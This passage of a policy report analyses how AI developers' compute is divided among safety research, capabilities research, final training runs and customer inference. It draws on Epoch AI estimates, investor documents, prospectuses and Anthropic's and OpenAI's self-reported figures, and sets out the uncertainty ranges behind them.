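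Interpretability research studies how models work internally. It seldom makes a model more capable immediately, but it might eventually, and Dean and Larsen's wording is inconsistent about such cases. They define capabilities compute as having "any positive capabilities effects", but they allow non-capabilities research to have minimal ones. An interpretability project that slightly improves training fits both descriptions. The looser standard is more practical, because the strict one could leave almost nothing in the non-capabilities category. Interpretability is a natural candidate for the narrow safety exemption in Westover and Sheffield's definition. If regulators removed that exemption to simplify the definition, all interpretability work would count as capabilities, whatever its results.

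Coding agents used by product teams expose a different gap. Suppose an agent repairs the billing page of a company's app. This is internal inference, but it does nothing to make the next model more capable. Dean and Larsen divide internal inference only into capabilities and safety, and they define safety as whatever lacks significant effects on capabilities. Taken literally, this definition makes the repair safety work. They probably didn't intend this, and they say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". The repair fits more naturally under Westover and Sheffield's exemption for narrow product development.

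The same product team might next ask the agent to build software that lets the model work unsupervised for hours. This is also product development, but it improves the product by making the AI system more capable, so it would tend to count as capabilities work under both schemes. Sorting jobs by team would not separate the two tasks.

The compute used to answer a customer can change category later. Dean and Larsen move the compute for a conversation into the capabilities total if the company trains on the text or a paraphrase of it. Otherwise a company could offer cheap access in exchange for training data and report all the compute as serving customers. Westover and Sheffield want to protect outside access, but they also want a definition that companies can't evade by redescribing their work, which is a reason to treat this compute the same way.

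This rule is awkward to apply because a company may not train on a conversation until months after it takes place, while Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a ledger every two weeks. The company would have to either revise old ledgers or estimate in advance how much traffic it will reuse. An assessor should treat the latest figure for reused traffic as provisional.

### How the total changes the safety share

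Even after a company has decided how to classify every hard case, its safety share depends on which total it divides by. The invented ledger has no line for safety work, so the table below counts non-capabilities research as safety work. The right-hand column also counts the safeguard classifiers.

| Total | Non-capabilities research | Non-capabilities research plus safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 4.0% | 8.0% |
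| All compute except idle chips | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Research compute | 5.9% | 11.1% |

The 5.9% is 4 divided by 68, the sum of the two research lines. The 8.6% is 8 divided by 93. The 11.1% is 8 divided by 72, with safeguards counted in both the safety figure and the total. A company could choose any figure from 4% to 11% and defend its arithmetic.

The 5.9% happens to be close to Anthropic's own estimate for July 2026, but an invented example can't corroborate it.

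The 4% for non-capabilities research could also overstate or understate the company's safety work. It may include research unrelated to safety, such as a study of how customers use an app, and it leaves out safety research that makes models more capable, because that counts as capabilities research.

Whether to count safeguard classifiers as safety compute depends on the risk question. They protect the public from misuse, so they belong in a figure for total safety compute. But counting them does little to show whether safety research is keeping pace with capabilities research, and the compute they need grows with customer traffic. Suppose traffic in the example doubles, safeguard compute doubles with it, and everything else stays the same. Safety's share of non-idle compute then rises from 8.6% to 10.2% with safeguards included, but falls from 4.3% to 3.4% without them. The company could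 report either an increase or a decrease, although its safety researchers have as much compute as before.

Idle chips make little difference in this example, but they could matter more when a new data centre opens. If the company in the ledger received 30 more units of compute and had not yet switched them on, non-capabilities research would fall from 4% to 3.1% of all compute but stay at 4.3% of non-idle compute.

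Companies may also count different things in the total. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI account differently for sales of their models through partners' clouds. Anthropic books all the revenue and pays its partners for the compute, plus a share of the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so its total for Anthropic includes compute for these sales, which its earlier totals for OpenAI leave out.

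Adding 15 units of such capacity to the invented ledger would lower non-capabilities research from 4% to 3.5% of all compute. Its share of research compute would stay at 5.9%, because the partners' chips serve customers. Research compute is therefore usually the better denominator for comparing companies' safety research, as long as the companies define research the same way. All compute is more useful for measuring how much of its computing power a company devotes to research.

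### Whether safety and capabilities can be separated

A more basic objection is that no set of categories can separate safety work from capabilities work. Alignment and capability are properties of AI systems, and a single piece of research can change both. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, helped researchers get models to do what people intended and also helped turn language models into popular products.

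Research is hard to sort by purpose. Two researchers could run the same experiment, one hoping to make models more honest and the other more accurate, and the computing records would look identical. Sorting by effect is no easier, because the effects may appear only years later or in another company's model.

Both pairs of authors accept much of this. Dean and Larsen concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that many edge cases exist. They argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't use compute labelled as non-capabilities to make large gains in capabilities. Westover and Sheffield say that a perfect measure of what improves capabilities isn't feasible, so they ask for a rule that experts can apply consistently and that slows progress when regulators or companies use it as a limit.

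That reply is convincing for a limit on capabilities work, where it is safer to count too much. It is less convincing for an assessor who wants to know how much a company does for safety, because the same rule understates safety work. If one company built safety training into its main reinforcement-learning run and another gave a separate safety team its own chips, the second would report a higher safety share even if the first company's models were safer. A company that wanted to improve its figure might move safety researchers away from its most capable models, because safety work on those models is more likely to affect capabilities.

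An assessor can reduce this problem by asking for mixed work to be listed separately. If 10 of the 64 points of capabilities research in the invented ledger served both purposes, safety's share of research compute would be between 5.9% and 20.6%, depending on whether the mixed work counts. The width of that range shows how much the answer depends on the definition. The assessor would add the mixed work to capabilities when the question is about capability growth, and give both ends of the range when it is about safety effort.

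Companies will have more reason to label capabilities work as something else if the figures start to have consequences. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that limits on inputs such as compute seem "fairly easy to game". Dean and Larsen list misclassified capabilities work among the loopholes that worry them most, and note that it can happen without explicit deception. A manager choosing between two defensible labels may pick the convenient one. Dean and Larsen propose an outside audit, and would also have the company publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects so that readers could judge the labels for themselves.

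Anthropic expects its own published measurements to shift if companies coordinate on pacing. They could shift because chips move to other work or because staff start describing the same work differently. An assessor needs figures from before and after the shift, under the same definitions, to tell these apart. If a company changes its definitions, it should publish figures for at least one period under both the old and the new ones.

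## Estimating the allocation from public records

Outsiders can't see the job logs that these sorting rules apply to, so they work from electricity figures, cloud bills, share-offering documents, leaked investor papers and what analysts can learn about data centres. An assessor first estimates a company's total compute from these records, then divides it between research and serving customers, and finally separates the training of released models from other research. The estimates get rougher with each step because fewer records are relevant to it.

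### The total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five companies at the end of December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
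| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

Developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, so Epoch AI (2026) estimates them from indirect evidence such as power capacity and spending. It gives each uncertain input a range, draws values from those ranges many times and calculates a total for each draw, a method known as Monte Carlo simulation. The resulting interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these totals. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ranges involve some guesswork, so the intervals partly reflect its researchers' judgement.

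OpenAI is the easiest of the five to estimate because it has disclosed its power capacity: about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI turns the last of these into a number of chips in three steps:

1. It decides what the 1.9 gigawatts measures. The researchers put a 90% chance on the computing equipment alone and 10% on the whole facility, including cooling, in which case the equipment's share is smaller by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. After they allow for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's own figure, the median is 1,950 megawatts.
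2. It works out which chips draw that power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match the mix Nvidia sold that year, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters before the chips start work.
3. It converts the chips to H100-equivalents. With its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s.

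The estimate of OpenAI's computing power depends a good deal on the mix of chips. Its 1,950 megawatts would have powered about 1.34 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s, or about 2.36 million if all were GB200s. Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.74 million lies between the two.

Spending gives a second estimate of the total. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which at $2 per GPU-hour would rent an average of 930,000 H100s all year. Because the fleet was growing, the year-end number should be well above that average. Epoch AI's power method gives 384,000 for the end of 2024, and a fleet that grew from there to 1.74 million at a constant percentage rate would have averaged about 900,000, close to the figure from spending. Epoch AI's own spending model, which also accounts for uncertainty in prices and growth, gives 1.64 million for the end of 2025,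 with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

The two models agree closely here, but less so for the end of 2024, when the spending model gives 506,000, about a third more than the power model. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly, whereas the spending model has to convert a year's spending into a rate at one moment.

The two routes conflict for Anthropic. The main power figure, 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI, as a competitor, had reasons to skew it. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic also runs on Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2, which does less arithmetic per watt than the newer Nvidia designs. The mix of chips matters less than the power figure, since raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

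Reported cloud spending implies a much smaller fleet. Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. If spending grew smoothly, it reached an annual rate of nearly $11 billion by the end of 2025. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 610,000 H100-equivalents, which is half of Epoch AI's median and below the bottom of its interval. Epoch AI suggests possible reasons for the gap, including new capacity that arrived late in the year, cheaper Google and Amazon chips, and differences in accounting.

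Evidence from data centres favours the larger figure. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. A site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also uses would add about 200,000. Together, the two sites exceed the total implied by the bills, without counting any Nvidia or Google chips. An assessor who had only the bills and a standard chip price would probably have been wrong by a factor of about two.

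The conflict also affects estimates of growth. No one has published a power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so Epoch AI estimates that year's compute from spending and gets 209,000 H100-equivalents. Comparing this with the 1.19 million for 2025 suggests that Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold in a year, while its reported spending grew 2.7-fold. Some of the apparent growth may come from the change of method.

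These totals go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending.

### Labs inside larger companies, and rented chips

Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, but their AI labs get only part of them. The companies use the rest for cloud customers, ad selection and other work. Epoch AI tries to count only compute for frontier AI and basic research, but says the boundary is unclear. For example, it is unsure how much of Google DeepMind's research supports Google's ordinary products, and it has no firm rule on whether to count image and video models.

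This is why the intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are so wide. Better counts of Google's chips would narrow Google DeepMind's interval only a little, because most of the uncertainty is about how Google divides the chips internally. The intervals also overlap with OpenAI's, so nobody outside the companies can say with confidence which lab had the most compute at the end of 2025.

Renting creates a risk of counting the same chips twice. Anthropic rents capacity from Google, so Epoch AI leaves those chips out of Google DeepMind's total. Anthropic also signed deals between May and October 2026 to rent up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's compute through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). An assessor who counted SpaceX's chips by owner and Anthropic's by user would include this capacity in both totals.

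The computing power that serves models sold through partners' clouds is harder to assign, and the companies account for these sales differently. Epoch AI estimates this capacity for Anthropic from the revenue Anthropic shared with cloud partners in 2025, reportedly $360 million. If the partners kept 20% to 40% of sales, the sales came to roughly $1 billion, and serving them took about 10% of Anthropic's compute. For OpenAI, the equivalent capacity in Microsoft's cloud could be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's revenue from these sales, which weakens the case for counting the chips as OpenAI's.

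### Dividing OpenAI's compute in 2024

Electricity figures can't show what the chips were doing, so estimates of the division start from money. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI used press reports of documents that the company had shown to investors. These gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts, and Epoch AI assumed two, so that the amount spent in 2024 was $2 billion:

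- Research compute: $3 billion + $2 billion = $5 billion
- All compute: $5 billion + $1.8 billion = $6.8 billion
- Research share: 5 ÷ 6.8 ≈ 74%

Epoch AI combines training and research because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes them. The accounting assumption changes the share only slightly. The share would be 77% if OpenAI had spread the research cost over three years and 69% if it had not spread the cost at all. The amount varies more, from $4 billion to $6 billion.

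The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter of that year are projections. Epoch AI checks the documents against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. Spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave a margin of around 50%, which is plausible but does not confirm the figures.

The next step is to estimate what OpenAI spent on final training runs and subtract it. Epoch AI took the models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. It costed GPT-4.5 separately, from the size of the cluster and the length of the run:

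| Input for GPT-4.5 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in the cluster | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million, and multiplying the three high values gives about $1.2 billion. The geometric midpoints, which suit quantities that are multiplied together, are roughly 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per hour, which give a cost of about $390 million.

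For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP of each training run and converted it to dollars. It estimated that GPT-4o took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, the midpoint comes to about 16 million GPU-hours and just over $30 million. For the o-series reasoning models, which OpenAI built on existing models, Epoch AI assumed 1% to 30% of the base model's compute. For the video model Sora Turbo, it could narrow the training compute only to between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP.

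All the final runs together cost about $500 million, or a tenth of research compute, and GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that. The estimate is crude, but only a very large error would overturn the finding that final runs used less than half of research compute. Even if GPT-4.5 had cost $1.2 billion, which is less than a quarter of research compute, the other models would have had to cost $1.3 billion to bring the total to half.

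The remaining $4.5 billion is the spending that Epoch AI could not attribute to a released model. Denain and Wu list experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Because the figure comes from subtraction, it also includes safety studies, evaluations, failed runs, staff use of models and chips sitting idle between jobs, if OpenAI booked them as research. It can also include the final training run of a model released after the period ended.

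Unreleased models can make the remainder misleading. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes three Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that the company has not released. An outsider estimating Anthropic's allocation now would count their training in the remainder, along with small experiments. If Anthropic released one of them next year, the outsider would have to reclassify part of that remainder as a final training run.

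Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute spending of $16.3 billion roughly evenly between research and inference, or about $8 billion each. On that estimate, spending on research compute rose by around 60%. Research's share still fell from about 74% to 50%, because inference spending grew much faster, from $1.8 billion to about $8 billion.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

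MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Their prospectuses report what they spent on research compute, so leaked documents aren't needed for those figures. Outsiders can also estimate the cost of the final training runs because most of the companies' models are public.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Final runs as share of research compute |
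|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu match each period to the models released one quarter later and convert FLOP to dollars as they do for OpenAI. Their simulation applies each draw of the utilisation rate and chip price to every model, because they assume that both depend mainly on the market and the period. Errors in these values therefore don't cancel out between models, whereas they would if each model had its own draw.

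MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, which cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train, with a median estimate of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops from 22.6% to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is too low, because Denain and Wu could remove Hailuo's final training runs from the calculation but not the research that led up to them.

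The companies' accounts also differ in what they cover. MiniMax rents all its research compute from cloud providers, while Z.ai owns some equipment and its figure includes only fees to outside providers. Z.ai's true research compute was therefore somewhat larger, and the share for final runs may be smaller than 12.3%.

Denain and Wu wondered whether companies that trail the frontier would devote more of their research compute to final runs, since they can copy what the leaders have worked out. MiniMax fits that idea but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Uncertainty about Hailuo could by itself explain the difference. The finding that final runs take a small share of research compute is better supported, because it holds at companies whose research budgets differ more than twentyfold.

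The division between research and customers varies far more. In Epoch AI's breakdown, research took 79% of MiniMax's compute spending and 95% of Z.ai's, because neither company had much revenue. Neither figure is a useful guide to OpenAI or Anthropic. Errors also enter easily, even when prospectuses are available. The breakdown puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025, almost the same as Denain and Wu's figure for a full year ending at the same time. One of the two periods is probably wrong.

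### What Anthropic's share offering adds

The $4.1 billion for Anthropic's research compute in 2025 comes from a press report of the company's training spending. Epoch AI inferred the $2.7 billion for inference from Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. Revenue was $4.5 billion and the margin was 40%, so those costs were the other 60%, or $2.7 billion. By these estimates, research accounted for 60% of compute spending. The calculation treats all the direct costs as inference compute, so the true inference figure is lower if they include customer support or payment fees. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative".

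Many researchers had hoped that company prospectuses would fill such gaps, and Anthropic filed to sell shares on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is preliminary, and the US regulator has not ruled on its accuracy, but a company's own accounts are better evidence than a leak. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure for the first half of the year. Forlini reports $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter. An amended filing a week later added the third quarter, for which Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives nearly $10 billion.

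These are totals for compute and infrastructure, with no division between research and serving customers. An assessor can still set limits on the division by using revenue, which was $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17.0 billion in the third. Call the part of revenue left after paying for customers' compute the serving margin. At a serving margin of 70%, customers' compute in the second quarter cost 30% of $11.6 billion, or $3.5 billion. The other $2.1 billion of the compute bill, or 38%, went to everything else, which was mostly research. Other margins give very different answers:

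| Assumed serving margin | Research and other uses, Q2 2026 | Research and other uses, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 32% |
| 70% | 38% | 49% |
| 80% | 59% | 66% |

If the serving margin had still been 40% in the second quarter, customers' compute would have cost $6.9 billion, more than the whole compute bill. The margin must therefore have been at least 52%, but research could still have taken almost any share of compute from nothing to two thirds. The filing's totals can't show whether research took a smaller share of Anthropic's compute in 2026 than the 60% estimated for 2025.

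The research share may not even have risen between the two quarters. It grew by 11 percentage points if the margin stayed at 70%, but didn't change if the margin fell to about 63%. A fall is plausible because Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters and that compute became more expensive.

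In its amended filing, Anthropic attributes much of the increase in cost to $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's statement that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts. Suppose long contracts cost $2 per GPU-hour and short ones cost $3. A company that spent $5 billion on each would get 2.5 billion GPU-hours from the long contracts and 1.7 billion from the short ones. If it used the long-term chips for research and the short-term chips to serve customers, research would account for half the spending but 60% of the chip time.

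The prospectus also reports a much larger sum, about $895 billion, that Anthropic has committed under contracts lasting up to two decades, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. This sum has little to do with current use, and some of the data centres do not exist yet. The contracts indicate how much capacity the company expects to need, but not how it will divide that capacity.

### What the accounts leave out

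Company accounts are meant to show investors profit, and their categories only roughly match the uses of compute. For example, OpenAI serves around a billion people, many of whom pay nothing. A company could count the cost of serving free users as a direct cost of its service, or as marketing, because some of them will later subscribe. If a company reported $6 billion of inference for paying customers as a direct cost and put another $2 billion for free users under marketing, an outsider who relied on gross margin would miss a quarter of its external inference and might mistakenly count it as research.

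Work for the company's own staff causes an error in the same direction. An accountant would naturally record research agents' internal inference as research. If automation doubled that inference, the accounts would show more research compute without showing why. An assessor interested in automation therefore needs the company's own figures for agent use.

Chip prices vary between companies as well as between contracts. Anthropic's reported spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but according to the memo it had about 75% as much power capacity. Cheaper chips from Amazon and Google may explain part of that gap. If so, an outsider who applied one market price to both companies would underestimate Anthropic's compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also all invested in Anthropic, and a supplier that has invested in its customer may offer terms that published prices don't reflect.

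Neither spending nor electrical capacity shows whether a chip is in use. A company pays for reserved chips even when they are idle, and methods based on electrical capacity count every installed chip as if it were running at full speed. Idle chips are probably spread unevenly, since a company may keep spare capacity for sudden customer demand while its research clusters run almost continuously. An accountant would still record the spare chips as a cost of serving customers.

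Measuring compute in FLOP instead of dollars could nearly double the share attributed to final runs. OpenAI's final runs took 9.6% of research spending in 2024. If those runs used their chips twice as fully as the experiments did, they accounted for about 18% of the FLOP, which is still a minority.

Changes in financing can also make figures from different years hard to compare. Anthropic has begun to set up dedicated data centres under a programme called Anthropic Direct, for which Forlini puts rent payments at $125.2 billion over five-year leases, excluding interest. Some costs that used to be part of a cloud bill may in future be recorded as lease or financing costs. An assessor comparing 2025 with 2027 would have to check that the compute expense covers the same things in both years.

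### Testing the estimates against Anthropic's disclosure

Companies seldom release anything that lets outsiders check such estimates. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, made the same point on X, adding that many of the models released in 2026 took far less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

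An outsider could easily overestimate a training run by assuming that it used a whole cluster. The Indiana campus had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Anthropic had used all of them on one model for 120 days, at 40% utilisation, the run would have taken about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, some 19 times the 10^26 FLOP limit that most of its 2026 models stayed under. At that rate, the campus could reach the limit in about six days. Although cluster size is good evidence of what a company could train, it is a poor guide to its actual training runs, particularly if many experiments share the chips.

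The statement applies to most of the models released in 2026, but the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more, as the forum user Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to backslashN. An upper bound for most models also doesn't show how far off any particular estimate was.

The disclosure mostly helps the subtraction method. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's cost from the size of a cluster and the length of a run, the approach that seems most likely to give too high a figure. If the true cost were half that estimate, final runs' share of OpenAI's 2024 research compute would fall from about 10% to about 6%, which would strengthen the conclusion that most research compute goes to other work.

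Anthropic's spending supports the same conclusion. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour costs about $140 million. At 15% utilisation, the bottom of the range that Denain and Wu use for pre-training, it costs about $370 million. Five such runs would have taken between 4% and 10% of the roughly $19 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months of 2026. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, which could raise the cost, but these runs would have to cost several times more to account for most of that spending.

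Kaplan's statement doesn't test the other estimates. The totals come from power, spending and data centres, and the division between research and customers comes from accounts, so both could be wrong in either direction even if every training estimate were correct.

The table below collects these errors. The ten percentage points for the division are a rough judgement based on the accounting problems above, and the other ranges come from the estimates themselves. For uses that leave no public trace, outsiders depend on figures that companies choose to publish, as Anthropic has begun to do, or on audits of job logs like the one Dean and Larsen propose.

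| Quantity | Public evidence | How closely outsiders can estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute of OpenAI or Anthropic | Power capacity, spending, data centres | About 30% below to 45% above the central figure |
| Total compute of Google DeepMind or Meta's AI lab | The parent company's chips, less estimated other uses | About 40% below to 65% above the central figure |
| Research and customer shares, when reports or accounts give both | Prospectuses, press reports of investor documents | Perhaps ten percentage points either way |
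| Research and customer shares, when only total spending is known | Spending, revenue and an assumed margin | 17% to 66% for research at Anthropic in mid-2026 |
| Final runs as a share of research compute | Costs of released models | Within a factor of about two; probably under a quarter |
| Training compute of one undocumented model | Cluster size, length of run, price | Within a factor of several; too high for most Claude models |
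| Compute for staff's AI agents | None | Cannot see; mixed into research |
| Compute for safety work | None | Cannot see; mixed into research |
| Compute for unreleased models | Occasional company statements | Can learn that a model exists, but not what it used |
| Idle chips | None | Cannot see; included in totals and spending |

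## Reading the figures companies publish about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on two of the uses of computing power that outsiders can't see. Anthropic reported how much of its research compute went to safety work in one week of July 2026, and OpenAI has reported twice on how heavily its researchers use AI agents. The companies have records that no outsider has, but they choose which week to measure, what to count and what to divide it by.

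### Anthropic's week in July

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute between 13 and 20 July. According to IT之家, the company called its percentages conservative because they left out work that improves both capabilities and safety, as well as the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers. Dean and Larsen proposed similar rules for counting safety compute two months later. The 6% is therefore a reasonable figure for dedicated safety research, but it excludes some of the compute that makes Anthropic's models safer.

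A large training run or a burst of safety tests before a launch can easily distort a share measured over a single week. Nothing suggests that Anthropic picked its week to look good, but an outsider can't tell whether that week was typical.

The figure also goes out of date quickly. If Anthropic's spending grows fourfold a year, as You estimates, its compute bill rose by about 70% between mid-July and early December, and the company may have divided the new capacity differently.

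The 6% is a share of research compute, so it leaves out the chips that serve customers. The estimates from Anthropic's accounts are that research and other uses took 32% to 66% of its compute spending in the third quarter, depending on the serving margin. Safety work would then have taken about 2% to 4% of all compute spending, or $190 million to $400 million of the quarter's nearly $10 billion bill, if the July week was typical and safety work used chips at the average price. Even the low end is more than MiniMax spent on all its research compute in the year to September 2025. A small share of a very large budget can pay for a lot of safety research, but whether that is enough depends on how fast the rest of the budget is making models more capable.

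### Two readings of the 12%

Anthropic published a second figure for the same week, about 12%, and press accounts differ on what it measures. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research made up 12% of all research compute. IT之家 reports that safety work made up 12% of the compute for AI-driven research, which would be twice safety work's share of all research compute.

Both versions are plausible. IT之家 relays Anthropic's explanation that the percentages are conservative because mixed work doesn't count as safety, which applies to both figures only if both are safety shares. But EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a company considering such a limit would want to know the current share. IT之家's version seems somewhat more likely, but an assessor should check Anthropic's own wording before using the 12% figure.

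If IT之家 is right, the two percentages together set an upper limit on AI-driven research. The safety work inside AI-driven research can't exceed the company's total safety work, so:

AI-driven share of research compute ≤ 6% ÷ 12% = 50%

The true share could be far below that. If AI-driven research took 20% of research compute, it would account for 2.4 of the 6 percentage points that go to safety, and safety would make up 4.5% of the remaining research. Anthropic's safety work would then rely more heavily on AI-driven research than its other work does. One possible reason is that many safety experiments are small enough for an agent to run without a large cluster.

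If EconoTimes is right, a natural comparison for the 12% is another result in Anthropic's report, that Claude "leads" about 26% of the company's AI research work. To get the 26%, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "AI leads" is the second-highest level, where AI completes most of a task from high-level instructions and a person supervises.

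The 26% therefore measures work and the 12%, on this reading, measures chip time, so the two can easily differ. Suppose a company has 100 research tasks. One is a large training project that people lead, and it takes half of the compute. The other 99 tasks share the rest equally, and AI leads 26 of them. AI then leads 26% of the tasks, but these use only about 13% of the compute.

The 26% also depends heavily on where the scale separates one level from the next. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. By August, more than 90% was at or above the "AI collaborates" level, which Pistillo and colleagues describe as agents doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. With so much work just below the "AI leads" level, a modest improvement in the agents or a slightly more generous grader could move a lot of it up to that level.

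### What OpenAI reports about its agents

OpenAI published figures on its internal agents in two *Research acceleration* reports, on 6 September and 18 November 2026. The November report put the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices, which are what outside customers pay. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's research organisation was also using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

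An agent-workday is eight hours of agent runtime. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, OpenAI adds up the runtime of all the agents researchers start, including agents running at the same time and subagents that other agents start. The September figure of 3.1 agent-workdays therefore meant 24.8 hours of runtime for each eight-hour human workday. The November figure means 45.6 hours, or between five and six agents per person running throughout the workday.

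Runtime is a poor measure of how much research the agents complete. Ten agents that try the same task and fail add ten times as much runtime as one. Agents also need help. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. If a company included waiting time in its runtime, it could report five agent-workdays when the models had worked for only one.

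OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build research infrastructure. Its figures cover most but not all of these people's agent use. If the missing use comes from new tools, which OpenAI says are changing rapidly, the company may be undercounting the fastest-growing part of that use.

The figures also change quickly. In mid-August the median was just over $600 a day, so it roughly quadrupled by the November report. Emberson estimates the doubling time from OpenAI's data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Agent runtime per human workday rose by a factor of only 1.8. Researchers may have moved to more expensive models or used more tokens per hour. The typical researcher may also have been catching up with the heaviest users, which would raise the median faster than the total.

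### From dollars per researcher to a share of compute

An assessor can turn the $2,400 into a rough share of OpenAI's compute by assuming that the company has 1,500 researchers who each work 250 days a year:

- 1,500 researchers × 250 days × $2,400 = $0.9 billion a year at list prices
- $0.9 billion ÷ $50 billion, OpenAI's expected compute spending in 2026 = 1.8%
- If serving a model costs a third of its list price: $0.3 billion, or 0.6%

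The last line is the relevant one for compute allocation, because the $50 billion is what OpenAI pays for compute, whereas a list price also includes the company's profit and other costs. The one-third ratio of cost to list price is a guess, though it fits the serving margins of 60% to 80% used for Anthropic above, which imply a cost of 20% to 40% of revenue. Unreleased models are harder to convert because they have no list price, so the company has to choose one.

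The headcount is also an assumption, and doubling it to 3,000 would double the share. The calculation compares a rate of use from late 2026 with a budget for the whole year. Researchers used agents much less in January, so agents' share of 2026 compute was lower than the calculation implies. If use doubled three more times while the budget stayed the same, the share would rise from 0.6% to almost 5%.

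The largest error probably comes from using a median to estimate a total, which depends on the average. A few very heavy users can raise the average far above the median. In August, a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, over ten times the median. At least a tenth of researchers therefore used $7,000 or more a day, and another four tenths used at least $600. Even if the other half used nothing, the average was at least $940, or about 1.6 times the median.

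The true average was probably higher. If use followed a lognormal distribution, a curve with a long upper tail that often fits incomes, the two August figures would determine its spread, σ:

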